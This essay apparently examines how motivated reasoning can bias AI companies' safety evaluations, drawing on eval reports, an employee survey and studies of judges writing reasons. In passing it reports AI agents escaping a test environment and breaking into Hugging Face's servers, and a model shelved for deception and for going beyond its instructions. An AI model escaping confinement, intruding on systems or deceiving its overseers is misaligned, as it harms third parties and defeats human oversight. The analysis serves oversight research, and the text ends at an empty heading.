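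Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the author's own site, AI Lab Watch. The main complaint was that the companies published test results and a conclusion without explaining how they got from one to the other. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. Its model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but the company did not say what result would have meant that its models could already give such help. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic had said of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that one biology test had become too easy for its results to rule anything out. When it reported on Claude 4, it did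 not repeat this and said only that the models were below the test's threshold.

The models may still have been safe. But if a company never says which scores would change its mind, almost any scores will fit the verdict it prefers. Stein-Perlman thought this should be easy to fix. The Opus 4.6 system card, published eight months later, partly fixes it. In it, Anthropic gave thresholds for its biology tests and identified some results it did not rely on.

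### How hard the testers push

Testers have to decide how many attempts a model gets and how long to keep improving its tools, and the results can depend heavily on both. In its only test of AI research ability, Google DeepMind at first gave its model a single attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later allowed for several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman argued that several attempts are more realistic, since users can often pick the best of several outputs. A single attempt is also defensible if the test is meant to measure reliability.

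Stein-Perlman also gave the example of Meta, which tested a model on cyberattack tasks. Other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, and the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman did not think the model was dangerous, so Meta had reached a true verdict by bad reasoning. Another example was a set of AI research tasks on which METR got a score of 0.51 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while Anthropic got 0.21 from the same model. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to explain it.

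Whether Opus 4.6 passed one of Anthropic's own thresholds depended on the tools it was given. The task was to make a piece of computer code run faster, and the threshold was a 300-fold speedup, which represented 40 hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools, the model made the code run 427 times faster. With the standard scaffold, it achieved less than half that speedup. Anthropic published the higher figure and took it as a sign that current tools were limiting the model. A reviewer hoping for release could reply that one narrow task is weak evidence about a model's ability to do a researcher's job. A more worried reviewer might ask how much another month of work on the scaffold would improve results on the other tasks.

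Anthropic keeps reviewers from picking a weak version of the model by counting the best score that any version achieved during training. A similar rule about testers' effort is harder to write, and readers may not be able to tell when the testers stopped trying. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most left out the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

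### Whom to compare the model with

Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent on a set of questions about creative biology. Biologists with PhDs had scored 14 percent on some of those questions. The model also beat human experts on a computational biology benchmark. It was Anthropic's first model to pass the lower of two thresholds on all six tasks in a separate set related to pathogens.

By these comparisons the model looks like an expert, and a reviewer hoping to find danger could have ended the review there. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher of the biology thresholds then in force, because protocols that people wrote with its help still contained errors that would have made them fail. That judgment is reasonable, since answering questions is very different from making something work in a laboratory, and nobody knows what score on the creative biology questions would be dangerous.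 The company acknowledged being less sure of the verdict than it would have liked.

In another trial, 20 molecular biologists spent up to three days planning new biological work, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high as the internet group. But before the trial, Anthropic had registered a stricter standard that also required at least some participants to succeed completely, and the graders did not broadly regard any plan as likely to work. Registering the standard first meant the company could not pick a convenient comparison after seeing the scores.

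Comparisons with older models also leave room for a wanted verdict. Anthropic cited the virus protocol test as evidence that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful to experts than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It also disclosed that the people using Opus 4.6 had three days for the task, while the earlier group had four. The extra day might explain the whole difference.

### A survey of 16 colleagues

Anthropic surveyed 16 technical employees for its February verdict, asking whether better scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

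Several of those last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

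The inconsistent answers gave Anthropic good reason to follow up, but as METR pointed out in its review, Anthropic selected people because their answers implied more risk. If any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. Checking only the unwelcome answers can shift the overall result only toward less risk. People who ask "Must I believe this?" about bad news would be expected to check this way, although a busy team might do the same without wanting a particular verdict. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

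METR also saw the survey questions and found further problems. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a probability below 50 percent, so all 16 employees could have believed there was a 40 percent chance and the result would still have been none out of 16. The heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people toward low answers. Because of its own trials of how AI affects programmers' work, METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately. The employees' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent.

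Anthropic had also broadened the survey, which had previously concentrated on the heaviest users, to deliberately include people from general research channels and maintenance roles. It noted that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model may know little about what it can do. It had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold.

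Anthropic was expected to make two corrections to its published risk report in response to METR's review. One of the five employees had never directly said that the model fell short, and Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The report had also left out that the question was about "modest" improvements to scaffolding and tools.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz also thought the model was fit for release, but wrote that the system for deciding this had broken down and that other companies' systems were worse.

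Anthropic's wish to find the model below the threshold may have been fairly weak. Crossing the threshold would have required security that Anthropic already had and a written case about the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals, and Anthropic had decided to write a report of that kind anyway. It also described the verdict as more tenuous than for any previous model, and people who had talked themselves into the verdict would probably have sounded more certain.

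### How much protection is enough

Reviewers also have latitude in deciding when safeguards are sufficient, a decision OpenAI had to make for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, monitoring of the model's written reasoning and all its actions, and attempts by insiders and outsiders to get around the safeguards. It reported that Astra was significantly harder to trick into breaking its rules than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

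That is progress, but the safeguards may still not be good enough, because the newer model can also do more damage. If attackers succeed a third as often against a new model but each success does ten times as much harm, the expected harm more than triples. A reviewer who wants to release the model can cite the lower success rate, and one who doesn't can cite the higher expected harm.

OpenAI also sets its own safety requirements and decides when to go ahead. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. It restarted a large run on August 28. That OpenAI made the requirements stricter suggests it did not care only about launching quickly.

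Reviewers sometimes base a verdict on an earlier one. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, meaning the risk that the model acts on goals its makers did not intend. It had already judged this risk to be very low for Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable overall. It found no new cause for concern in Opus 5 and concluded that its risk was also very low. This is an efficient way to review a similar model, but any mistake in the first verdict carries over to the second. After several such reviews, the latest might contain little new evidence.

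### Stopping at the first welcome answer

Even if every choice is reasonable, the freedom to choose can produce a wrong verdict. Suppose a model is over a threshold, and a reviewer could analyze the test results in five defensible ways, for example with different human baselines or different rules for discarding faulty runs. Each analysis has a 20 percent chance of wrongly showing "below threshold", independently of the others.

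If a model is dangerous and each of five independent analyses has a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing it, a reviewer who picks one analysis beforehand has a 20 percent chance of getting the wrong answer. A reviewer who hopes for release may instead try the analyses one at a time and stop at the first that clears the model. The chance of finding one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. This reviewer may sincerely believe that the abandoned analyses were flawed.

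Readers also learn less from the published result. Suppose that each analysis correctly clears a safe model 90 percent of the time, and that a reader initially thinks the model is as likely to be safe as not. If the reviewer fixed the analysis in advance, a result of "below threshold" should make the reader about 82 percent confident that the model is safe. If the reviewer was free to try all five, a safe model would almost certainly pass at least one, but a dangerous model would also pass at least one 67 percent of the time, so the reader should be only about 60 percent confident. Someone who sees just the published analysis cannot tell which figure to use.

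Real analyses are unlikely to be independent, because they usually involve the same model and often the same scaffold. A bad scaffold could lower every score at once. If the five analyses always agreed, the chance of a wrong verdict would stay at 20 percent. Suppose instead that all five share a single result half the time and vary independently the other half. The correlation between any two is then 0.5, and the chance of finding a wrong but welcome answer is about 44 percent.

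Correlation has the opposite effect on a reviewer who clears the model only if all five analyses show "below threshold".

| Correlation between analyses | Chance that at least one wrongly clears the model | Chance that all five wrongly clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Correlated analyses therefore give a reviewer fewer chances to find a wanted answer, but they also make five matching results much less reassuring than they look. The middle row would change somewhat if the analyses were correlated differently. If they tend to go wrong in different circumstances, the wanted answer becomes easier to find, and if in every case exactly one of the five is wrong, the reviewer is certain to find it.

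The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who hopes to find danger in a harmless model.

### What auditors do with vague standards

Of the professions researchers have studied, auditors are the closest to AI safety reviewers. They check the accounts of companies that pay them, apply standards that often call for judgment, and sign a verdict that other people rely on.

In *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) gave experienced auditors an incentive to let a client use an aggressive reporting method and asked them to decide whether to allow it. The auditors justified aggressive reporting by interpreting the accounting standards to permit it. They were in much the same position as Hsee's recruiter with the mixed references. An auditor who thinks a client is too valuable to lose can't write that in the file, but can write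 that the standard permits the method. An auditor who was afraid of a lawsuit could presumably use the standards' vague wording to insist on caution.

Many American companies announce their annual earnings before the audit is finished. An auditor who then finds a mistake has to ask the managers to correct a figure that investors have already seen. An experiment by Bhaskar, Hopkins and Schroeder suggested that this makes experienced auditors more lenient toward the managers' figures. Reviewers in an AI company could become more lenient in a similar way when customers already know the launch date, because objecting would mean asking for a public delay.

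Auditors use vague wording even though accounting standards are much more detailed than AI safety frameworks and auditors can face lawsuits and professional discipline, so AI reviewers may have more opportunity to do the same. But some people work in AI safety because the technology frightens them, which may make them less inclined to favor a positive verdict, and few auditors have a comparable motive.

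### Pressure toward release and toward alarm

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Reviewers at either company would know that a delay could be expensive for their employer and, if they own shares, for themselves.

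Reviewers may also have reasons to want to find danger. A researcher's reputation may be tied to past warnings, and a team that exists to study a threat may be reluctant to call it unlikely. Reviewers may also expect more blame for missing a real danger than for holding back a harmless model. A company might benefit from announcing that its model is too powerful to release, because the warning also advertises the model.

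How a company frames the question can favor one verdict before anyone looks at the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its testing of Astra because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber abilities. Six months earlier, Anthropic had also found it difficult to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold for AI research, but concluded that the model had not. OpenAI treated doubt as a reason to assume the worst, while Anthropic chose the lower verdict despite its doubts. Anthropic did take some of the precautions that the higher verdict would have required. Reviewers with the same evidence and degree of doubt could reach opposite verdicts under the two approaches.

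On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

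The decision kept OpenAI from launching the model, so a simple wish to sell it can't explain the decision. The reviewers may just have followed the evidence. Or they may have wanted something else, such as to avoid another public failure so soon after the break-in at Hugging Face. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know what standard the model had to meet before the tests began, and whether OpenAI would have rejected a more profitable model with the same results.

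Soon afterwards, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and he objected that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that the way the company had communicated about the firings would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

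OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It did not say publicly what the researchers had done.

Neither account shows that anyone reached a safety verdict through motivated reasoning. If the researchers are right, the dismissals could still give reviewers more room to reach the verdict they want, because a weak case for release is easier to make when colleagues who might object fear for their jobs. If OpenAI is right, it was enforcing a rule that outside reviewers also depend on, since companies will share less with them if confidential material leaks. But even a justified dismissal can make the remaining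 staff more careful about what they say.

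## What happens when reasons are written before the verdict

A company that can't remove all discretion from its safety reviews can still change how reviewers use it. One easy change would be to require reviewers to write their reasons before they record a verdict. Judges have long believed that writing disciplines their decisions, and researchers have tested the idea on judges and members of the public. The results are mildly encouraging, but the studies differ in how they asked for reasons and what they compared reason-writing with.

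### Three ways to ask for reasons

In a reasons-first procedure, a reviewer writes down what the evidence shows and then records whether the model is over the threshold. In a verdict-first procedure, the reviewer records the verdict and then explains it. Expected justification, which is separate from the order of writing, means the reviewer knows while still judging that someone will want reasons.

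When experimenters tell people to write reasons first, they often change more than one thing, because those people also learn that somebody wants their reasons. If they then judge better, either the writing or the expectation of having to give reasons could be responsible. If the comparison group writes nothing, the experiment can show that writing helps, but not that it has to come before the verdict. AI companies already make their reviewers write reports, so they mostly need to know whether the order matters, and few experiments have tested that.

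Explanations that people write after a decision can be a poor guide to what influenced them. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more. Liu (2016), in the law dissertation *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, reports that the judges in this experiment were more likely to convict a defendant who showed no sympathy for his victim. They wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict, and discussed precedent and policy but never the defendant's character.

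### Testing whether bias falls

To find out whether a procedure reduces bias, an experimenter has to vary both the biasing factor and the procedure. Suppose that reviewers all read the same test results and estimate the probability that a model is over a threshold. A coin toss decides whether a reviewer also hears that a large customer is waiting for the model (T = 1) or hears nothing (T = 0). A second toss decides whether the reviewer writes reasons first (P = 1) or follows the usual procedure (P = 0). Apart from random variation, the reviewers' estimates, Y, then follow this equation:

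Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·P + b3·T·P

Here b0 is the average estimate of reviewers who follow the usual procedure and hear nothing about a customer. Under that procedure, hearing about the customer changes the average estimate by b1, which is the bias. Writing reasons first changes the average estimate by b2 among reviewers who hear nothing. Among reviewers who write reasons first, hearing about the customer changes the average estimate by b1 + b3, so b3 is how much writing reasons first changes the bias.

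If news of a waiting customer lowers reviewers' estimates by 10 percentage points under the usual procedure and by 4 when they write their reasons first, b3 is +6, and writing first has removed more than half of the bias. If writing first instead makes everyone more cautious and raises every estimate by 8 points, b2 is +8 and b3 is zero. Fewer models would pass, but news of the customer would still lower estimates by 10 points.

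### Chinese judges and a stolen bribe

In September 2016, Liu ran an experiment of this kind with 145 serving judges taking short courses in Hangzhou, China. The judges read about a case in which three men robbed a woman in her car. To recover her handbag, she chased their motorcycle and knocked it over, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defense, which carries no penalty, or excessive self-defense, which is a form of manslaughter. Half of them also read that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, for which she would face a separate trial.

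About a third of the judges gave their verdict right away. Another third first wrote down the legal and factual reasons that could justify each of the two verdicts. The rest had to wait at least a minute with the case in front of them.

| Before deciding, the judges | Average sentence without the bribe (years) | Average sentence with the bribe (years) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing further | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
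| wrote reasons | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| waited one minute | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

For written reasons, b3 is 0.34 − 1.30, or −0.96 years, so writing removed about three-quarters of the bias in this sample. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error (how much it would vary from one sample of judges to another) of 0.53 years and a 95 percent range from about −2.0 to +0.1 years. The data are therefore compatible with writing having removed all of the bias or none of it. The result is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

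Only b3 measures whether the bribe's effect differed between judges who decided directly and those who wrote first. The bribe made a statistically significant difference to the judges who decided directly but not to those who wrote first. That alone doesn't show that its effect differed, because a gap can miss significance just because the groups are small, and these had about 25 judges each.

The verdicts are harder to interpret than the sentences. Among judges who decided directly, those who knew about the bribe convicted 15 percentage points more often than those who did not. The gap was 14 points among judges who had waited. Among judges who had written reasons, those who knew about the bribe convicted 3 points less often. None of these differences was statistically significant.

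The one-minute wait changed the gap in sentences by −0.97 years, almost exactly as much as writing did, with an even larger standard error of 0.59. Liu tentatively concluded that writing works by making judges deliberate. If so, an AI company may gain little from requiring written reasons, because safety reviewers already spend far longer on a file than these judges spent on the case. The judges who decided directly took about three and a half minutes, and those who wrote reasons took less than five and a half.

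Writing reasons first could also have shrunk the gap by making judges ignore everything about the defendant, including facts that should affect the sentence. Liu checked for this with a placebo test, in which the extra fact should count. A restaurant worker whose wages were three months late had stolen 23,172 yuan from coworkers. Half the judges read that he had recently been in prison for theft, which calls for a longer sentence under Chinese law. This added about a year to the average sentence whether judges decided directly or wrote reasons first, and slightly less if they waited. Writing reasons first therefore seems to have weakened the influence of an irrelevant fact but not of a relevant one, although the standard error was again large, at half a year.

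The placebo test is harder to interpret because judges also wrote different kinds of reasons in the two cases. In the robbery case, they wrote reasons for both verdicts, while in the theft case they wrote only why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate. Perhaps arguing both sides is what reduces bias, and judges who argued only for their own answer would still have punished the woman just as much for the bribe. The judges' confidence fits this explanation. When they wrote reasons first, it fell from 72 to 64 percent in the robbery case and rose from 70 to 76 percent in the theft case. These changes fit equally well with Liu's explanation that careful thought conflicted with the judges' first feelings about the woman in the robbery case, but that there was no such conflict in the theft case.

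*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), the published version of this work, adds a study in which having someone else write the reasons reinforced bias.

### Does the order matter?

The judges who went straight to a verdict in the robbery case wrote no reasons, so that experiment can't show whether reasons have to come before the verdict. Liu had compared the two orders a few months earlier in an experiment with 81 judges. In the case they decided, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had hit someone, who then spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the driver could easily repay. The law required full compensation. Of the judges who gave their verdict first and their reasons on the next page, 32 percent awarded the full amount, compared with 65 percent of those who wrote their reasons first. The judges who wrote their reasons first were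 also less sure that they were right (56 percent, compared with 69 percent).

That is a big difference, and since both groups wrote reasons, it is the best evidence that the order itself can change a decision. But every judge read the same facts about the driver, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to T, and it measures only b2. The change is an improvement only if the full award was correct, as Liu thought it was. Someone who believes that judges should be able to show mercy might say that writing first made them rigid. The groups may also have differed in how much they expected to justify their verdicts, if the request for reasons surprised judges who had already given one.

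Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, treat departures from legal rules as a separate matter from bias. They designed four preregistered experiments to test whether giving reasons affects people's willingness to depart from a rule when it conflicts with fairness to the parties, and whether such a departure becomes a precedent that affects easier cases later. Safety reviewers can face a similar conflict, for example when a model narrowly crosses a threshold that now looks badly chosen. A reviewer who sticks to the threshold is following the rule, but may be doing so because they want the model held back.

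### Who will read the reasons

Liu also told 25 judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously. These judges' decisions did not differ detectably from those of 27 judges who were told nothing about students. With so few judges, an effect could easily go unnoticed, and judges whose names stay secret have little reason to fear students' criticism.

A larger experiment had varied both the audience and the order of writing almost 30 years earlier. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and others did so afterwards. Some believed their answers were confidential, while the rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant who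 was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Everyone learned about the audience before giving their views, so the design separates the effect of expecting to justify an opinion from the effect of writing order.

Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A person who simply condemned capital punishment as barbaric would score 1. One who was torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person would score 3. To score higher, a person had to connect the competing considerations in some way. The researchers also measured how liberal people's stated views were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

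| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

When people didn't expect to justify their views, writing their thoughts before or after taking a stand made no real difference to how complex those thoughts were. The order mattered most when people expected to face someone whose views they didn't know. In that case, those who wrote their thoughts first had the most complex thoughts of any group. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism, in which people who can't tell what a listener wants to hear try to anticipate objections from every direction. People who had already taken a stand wrote simpler thoughts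 if they expected to justify it than if they didn't, apparently because they spent their effort on defending themselves.

When people knew their listener's views, writing first had the less welcome effect of shifting their own stated views toward the listener's. Compared with people who had no audience, they were 0.69 points more liberal before a liberal listener and 0.43 points more conservative before a conservative one. People who took their stand first did not shift significantly. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to adjust to a listener automatically, whatever the order. Instead, people seem to have worked through the listener's arguments as they wrote and partly persuaded themselves. The shift shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers accounted for the thoughts people had written down.

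Writing reasons first could therefore make a safety reviewer less independent. A reviewer who knows that the chief executive wants to launch may end up working out the chief executive's case. Someone writing for an outside evaluator with a reputation for alarm could likewise end up working out the evaluator's case.

Complex reasoning is also not necessarily accurate, since a reviewer can write a nuanced case for a wrong verdict. The four issues had no agreed answers, so nobody can say which participants judged them best. Even the group with the most complex reasoning averaged only about 2 out of 7 on the complexity scale.

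### When having to answer for a judgment helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how people judge when they expect to have to justify their judgments. The effects varied with the circumstances, and some kinds of accountability made bias worse. As Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) summarize in *An accountability account*, people tend to think more carefully when they learn before deciding that they will have to justify the decision, and don't know what their audience prefers. If they do know, they tend to choose whatever is easiest to defend to that audience. If they learn only after deciding that they must justify the decision, they look for justifications for what they have already done.

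In an interview for Beck's *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience and must not feel pressure to defend what they said or did earlier. Beck also reports, from a review of Tetlock's, that careful thought is more likely when people believe the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy. If they think the audience has no right to influence them, they may assert their views even more strongly or stop making an effort. Tetlock thinks most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

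These findings come largely from laboratories, where experimenters can control what participants know about their audience. Professionals usually know who their audience is. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, accountability could lead people to emphasize what was acceptable to the groups they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

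AI safety reviews meet some of the conditions. Anthropic's experts know from the start that they will have to publish a report, and its readers include outsiders with very different views. But senior colleagues approve the report, and their hopes for a launch may be obvious. And because the reports recur every few months, the experts may feel they have to defend the previous one.

### Reasons and party loyalty

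Liu's judges had no stake in what happened to the woman with the bribe, but a reviewer who hopes for a launch is more like a voter who wants one party's policies to succeed. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, tested 4,679 Americans who favored one of the two main parties. Participants read about a highway bill that either their own party or the opposing one supported. Their own party's support raised approval by 29.7 percentage points.

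Some participants had to explain their attitude to the bill in a few sentences before choosing whether to support it, which had almost no effect on the partisan gap. Others first had to do a cost-benefit calculation. They put a price on saving half an hour on a trip, multiplied it by the number of such savings the bill would produce, and subtracted the bill's cost. They were free to ignore the result, but the gap fell to 18.8 points. Doing both tasks reduced the gap no more than doing the calculation alone.

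Participants who didn't do the calculation before choosing did it afterwards, because Chen and Libgober didn't want people to drop out of only the more laborious conditions. Their experiment therefore compares calculating before choosing with calculating afterwards, and calculating first was better. For written reasons, it compares writing them with not writing them.

The partisan gap fell at least as much among people whose figures were inconsistent, so they didn't need to get the calculation right. Chen and Libgober suggest that thinking about costs and benefits turned people's attention to what the bill would achieve, whereas partisans who had to give a reason already had a vague but plausible one. Kunda's account would predict this. It also fits a condition from Lerner and Tetlock's review, that accountability has no effect on bias if the extra attention doesn't bring to mind any new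 way of solving the problem.

Writing reasons seemed to help more with a bias that doesn't come from wanting a particular conclusion. People often support a program equally whether it creates 500 jobs or 2,500. They were about 10 points more responsive to the difference when they had to give reasons, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Writing reasons may help people notice a number they would otherwise overlook, but do little to make them less attached to a conclusion they want.

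Part of the partisan gap may reflect sensible prior beliefs about which party to trust on roads, and the participants were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake in their answers. But the sample is many times larger than Liu's, and the motive is closer to the one that matters in a safety review. The failure of written reasons in this study therefore deserves more weight than their apparent success with the robbery case.

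A stronger instruction might have worked better. In an experiment on attitudes to a US energy law, which Chen and Libgober mention, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook urged people to be even-handed and told them they would have to justify their judgments. Party cues then had substantially less influence.

### Reasons for and against

*Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot study of 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges in Sweden. The judges said how much a witness's earlier conviction for arms trafficking and illegal possession of weapons damaged his credibility in an assault trial. Some first had to write down reasons why it would and why it wouldn't. Of the 143 professional judges who didn't have to write reasons, seven thought the conviction clearly or strongly damaging, compared with none of the 96 who did.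 The researchers estimated an 87 percent probability that the professionals who wrote reasons gave the conviction less weight, which they considered weak evidence. For lay judges, the probability was 38 percent.

Three-quarters of the professional judges in the comparison group already considered the conviction irrelevant, so there was not much bias to remove. Judges who received the longer form seem to have been less likely to return it, and the researchers excluded those who returned it without giving any reasons. The judges who remained may have been more patient or less busy than the others. Since every participant read about the conviction, this study, like Liu's motorcycle case, can measure a change in the answers but not the interaction between giving reasons and reading about the conviction.

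The wording of the request may matter as much as its timing. The Swedish judges and the judges in Liu's robbery case had to argue for both possible answers, and the professionals in both studies showed some sign of less bias. Chen and Libgober's participants had to explain only their own attitude and stayed as partisan as before. Liu also cites an experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues, in which an initial figure had less influence on experts' valuations of a car if they had discussed opposing reasons. The studies differ in too many ways for this pattern to prove much, but a company could easily ask for arguments on both sides.

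### How writing might change a decision

The extra time that writing takes could alone explain Liu's result, since a minute's wait worked about as well. Extra time doesn't explain why the people who wrote about the highway bill remained so partisan, because they presumably took longer too. Writing might also put professionals in a more professional frame of mind. In another of Liu's experiments, judges' awards changed somewhat after they answered a difficult legal question unrelated to the case.

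Self-criticism better explains what Tetlock and colleagues found, because the benefit appeared only when people expected to face someone whose views they couldn't guess. It explains the robbery case less naturally, because those judges were filling in an online form and nobody had told them to expect a discussion of their answers. But they may have been so used to writing for litigants and higher courts that they imagined such readers anyway.

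Lawyers have a more specific explanation. They say some decisions "won't write", meaning that the judge tries to set out the argument for a result they have in mind and finds that it fails. Liu quotes Judge Posner's remark that reasoning that seemed sound in the head may look "half-baked when written down". Judge Patricia Wald wrote that it is not so unusual for judges to switch the result partway through for this reason. Liu's evidence for this explanation is indirect. Judges who wrote first were less confident afterwards, but Liu didn't record which way they leaned before they wrote, so we don't know how many changed their minds.

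When a reviewer can't write a justification for the verdict they favor, that is an example of Kunda's constraint, that people can reach a conclusion they want only if they can find plausible reasons for it. This should happen mostly where the rules leave little room for interpretation. Suppose a policy states that a particular score means a model is over the threshold, and the model far exceeds that score. A reviewer who tries to write a paragraph clearing it will get stuck. If the policy says only that the risk must not be "severe", and there are five defensible ways to analyze the tests, the reviewer could probably write a paragraph either clearing or condemning the model without much trouble. Writing the reasons first may therefore help least in the reviews that most need help.

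### How many reviewers a test would need

Researchers testing a reasons-first procedure on AI safety reviewers would have trouble finding enough of them. Suppose *n* people are split equally between the conditions and σ is the standard deviation of their answers within each condition. The standard error of a simple difference between two halves of the sample is 2σ/√*n*. The interaction b3 is a difference between two differences, each based on half as many people, so its standard error is 4σ/√*n*. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size. If the procedure halves the bias, b3 is half as large as the bias and takes sixteen times as many people to detect as the bias itself.

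In Liu's robbery case, the comparison between writing and deciding directly involved 97 judges and had a standard error of 0.53 years. A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent level if the effect is about 2.8 times its standard error. If reviewers' answers varied as much as the judges' did, the required numbers would be roughly as follows.

| Share of the 1.30-year bias removed | Size of b3 (years) | People needed |
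|---|---|---|
| About three-quarters, as in Liu's sample | −0.96 | 230 |
| Half | −0.65 | 500 |
| A quarter | −0.33 | 2,000 |

Liu's estimate in the top row is probably too large, because small experiments tend to get noticed when chance has inflated their results.

If 300 AI safety reviewers each judged one file, and it made no detectable difference whether they wrote their reasons before or after the verdict, that would be weak evidence that the order doesn't matter. In Chen and Libgober's experiment, calculation cut the partisan gap by 10.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points, in a sample of 4,679. With 300 people, the standard error would have been about 11 points, and the experiment would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the effect. A yes-or-no verdict, such as whether to release a model, usually contains less information than a prison sentence in years,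 so an effect on it is usually harder to detect. Chen and Libgober note that detecting moderate interactions requires samples in the thousands, and they didn't think it realistic to recruit that many policymakers. There may not be thousands of AI safety reviewers to recruit either.

A few hundred reviewers might be enough if each judged several short files and gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The experimenter could assign each reviewer to write either the reasons first or the verdict first on every file, and include a launch date in only some of the files. Comparing each reviewer's answers across files would then remove much of the variation between strict and lenient reviewers. To isolate the effect of the order, the experimenter should tell all reviewers at the start that they will have to give reasons, and should name the same reader for everyone, preferably someone whose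 views the reviewers can't guess. The main practical difficulty is that experienced reviewers might work out the purpose of the experiment by the third file that mentions a launch date.

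## How a demand for reasons can move or strengthen bias

Voters in Chen and Libgober's highway experiment stayed about as partisan as before when they had to give reasons, and with some people the demand does harm. Skilled arguers may defend their side better. Others may keep the verdict they want and adjust their reasons to fit it. Someone who writes for an assigned side can come to believe in it, and someone who fears criticism may pick whichever verdict is easier to defend.

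### Practised arguers

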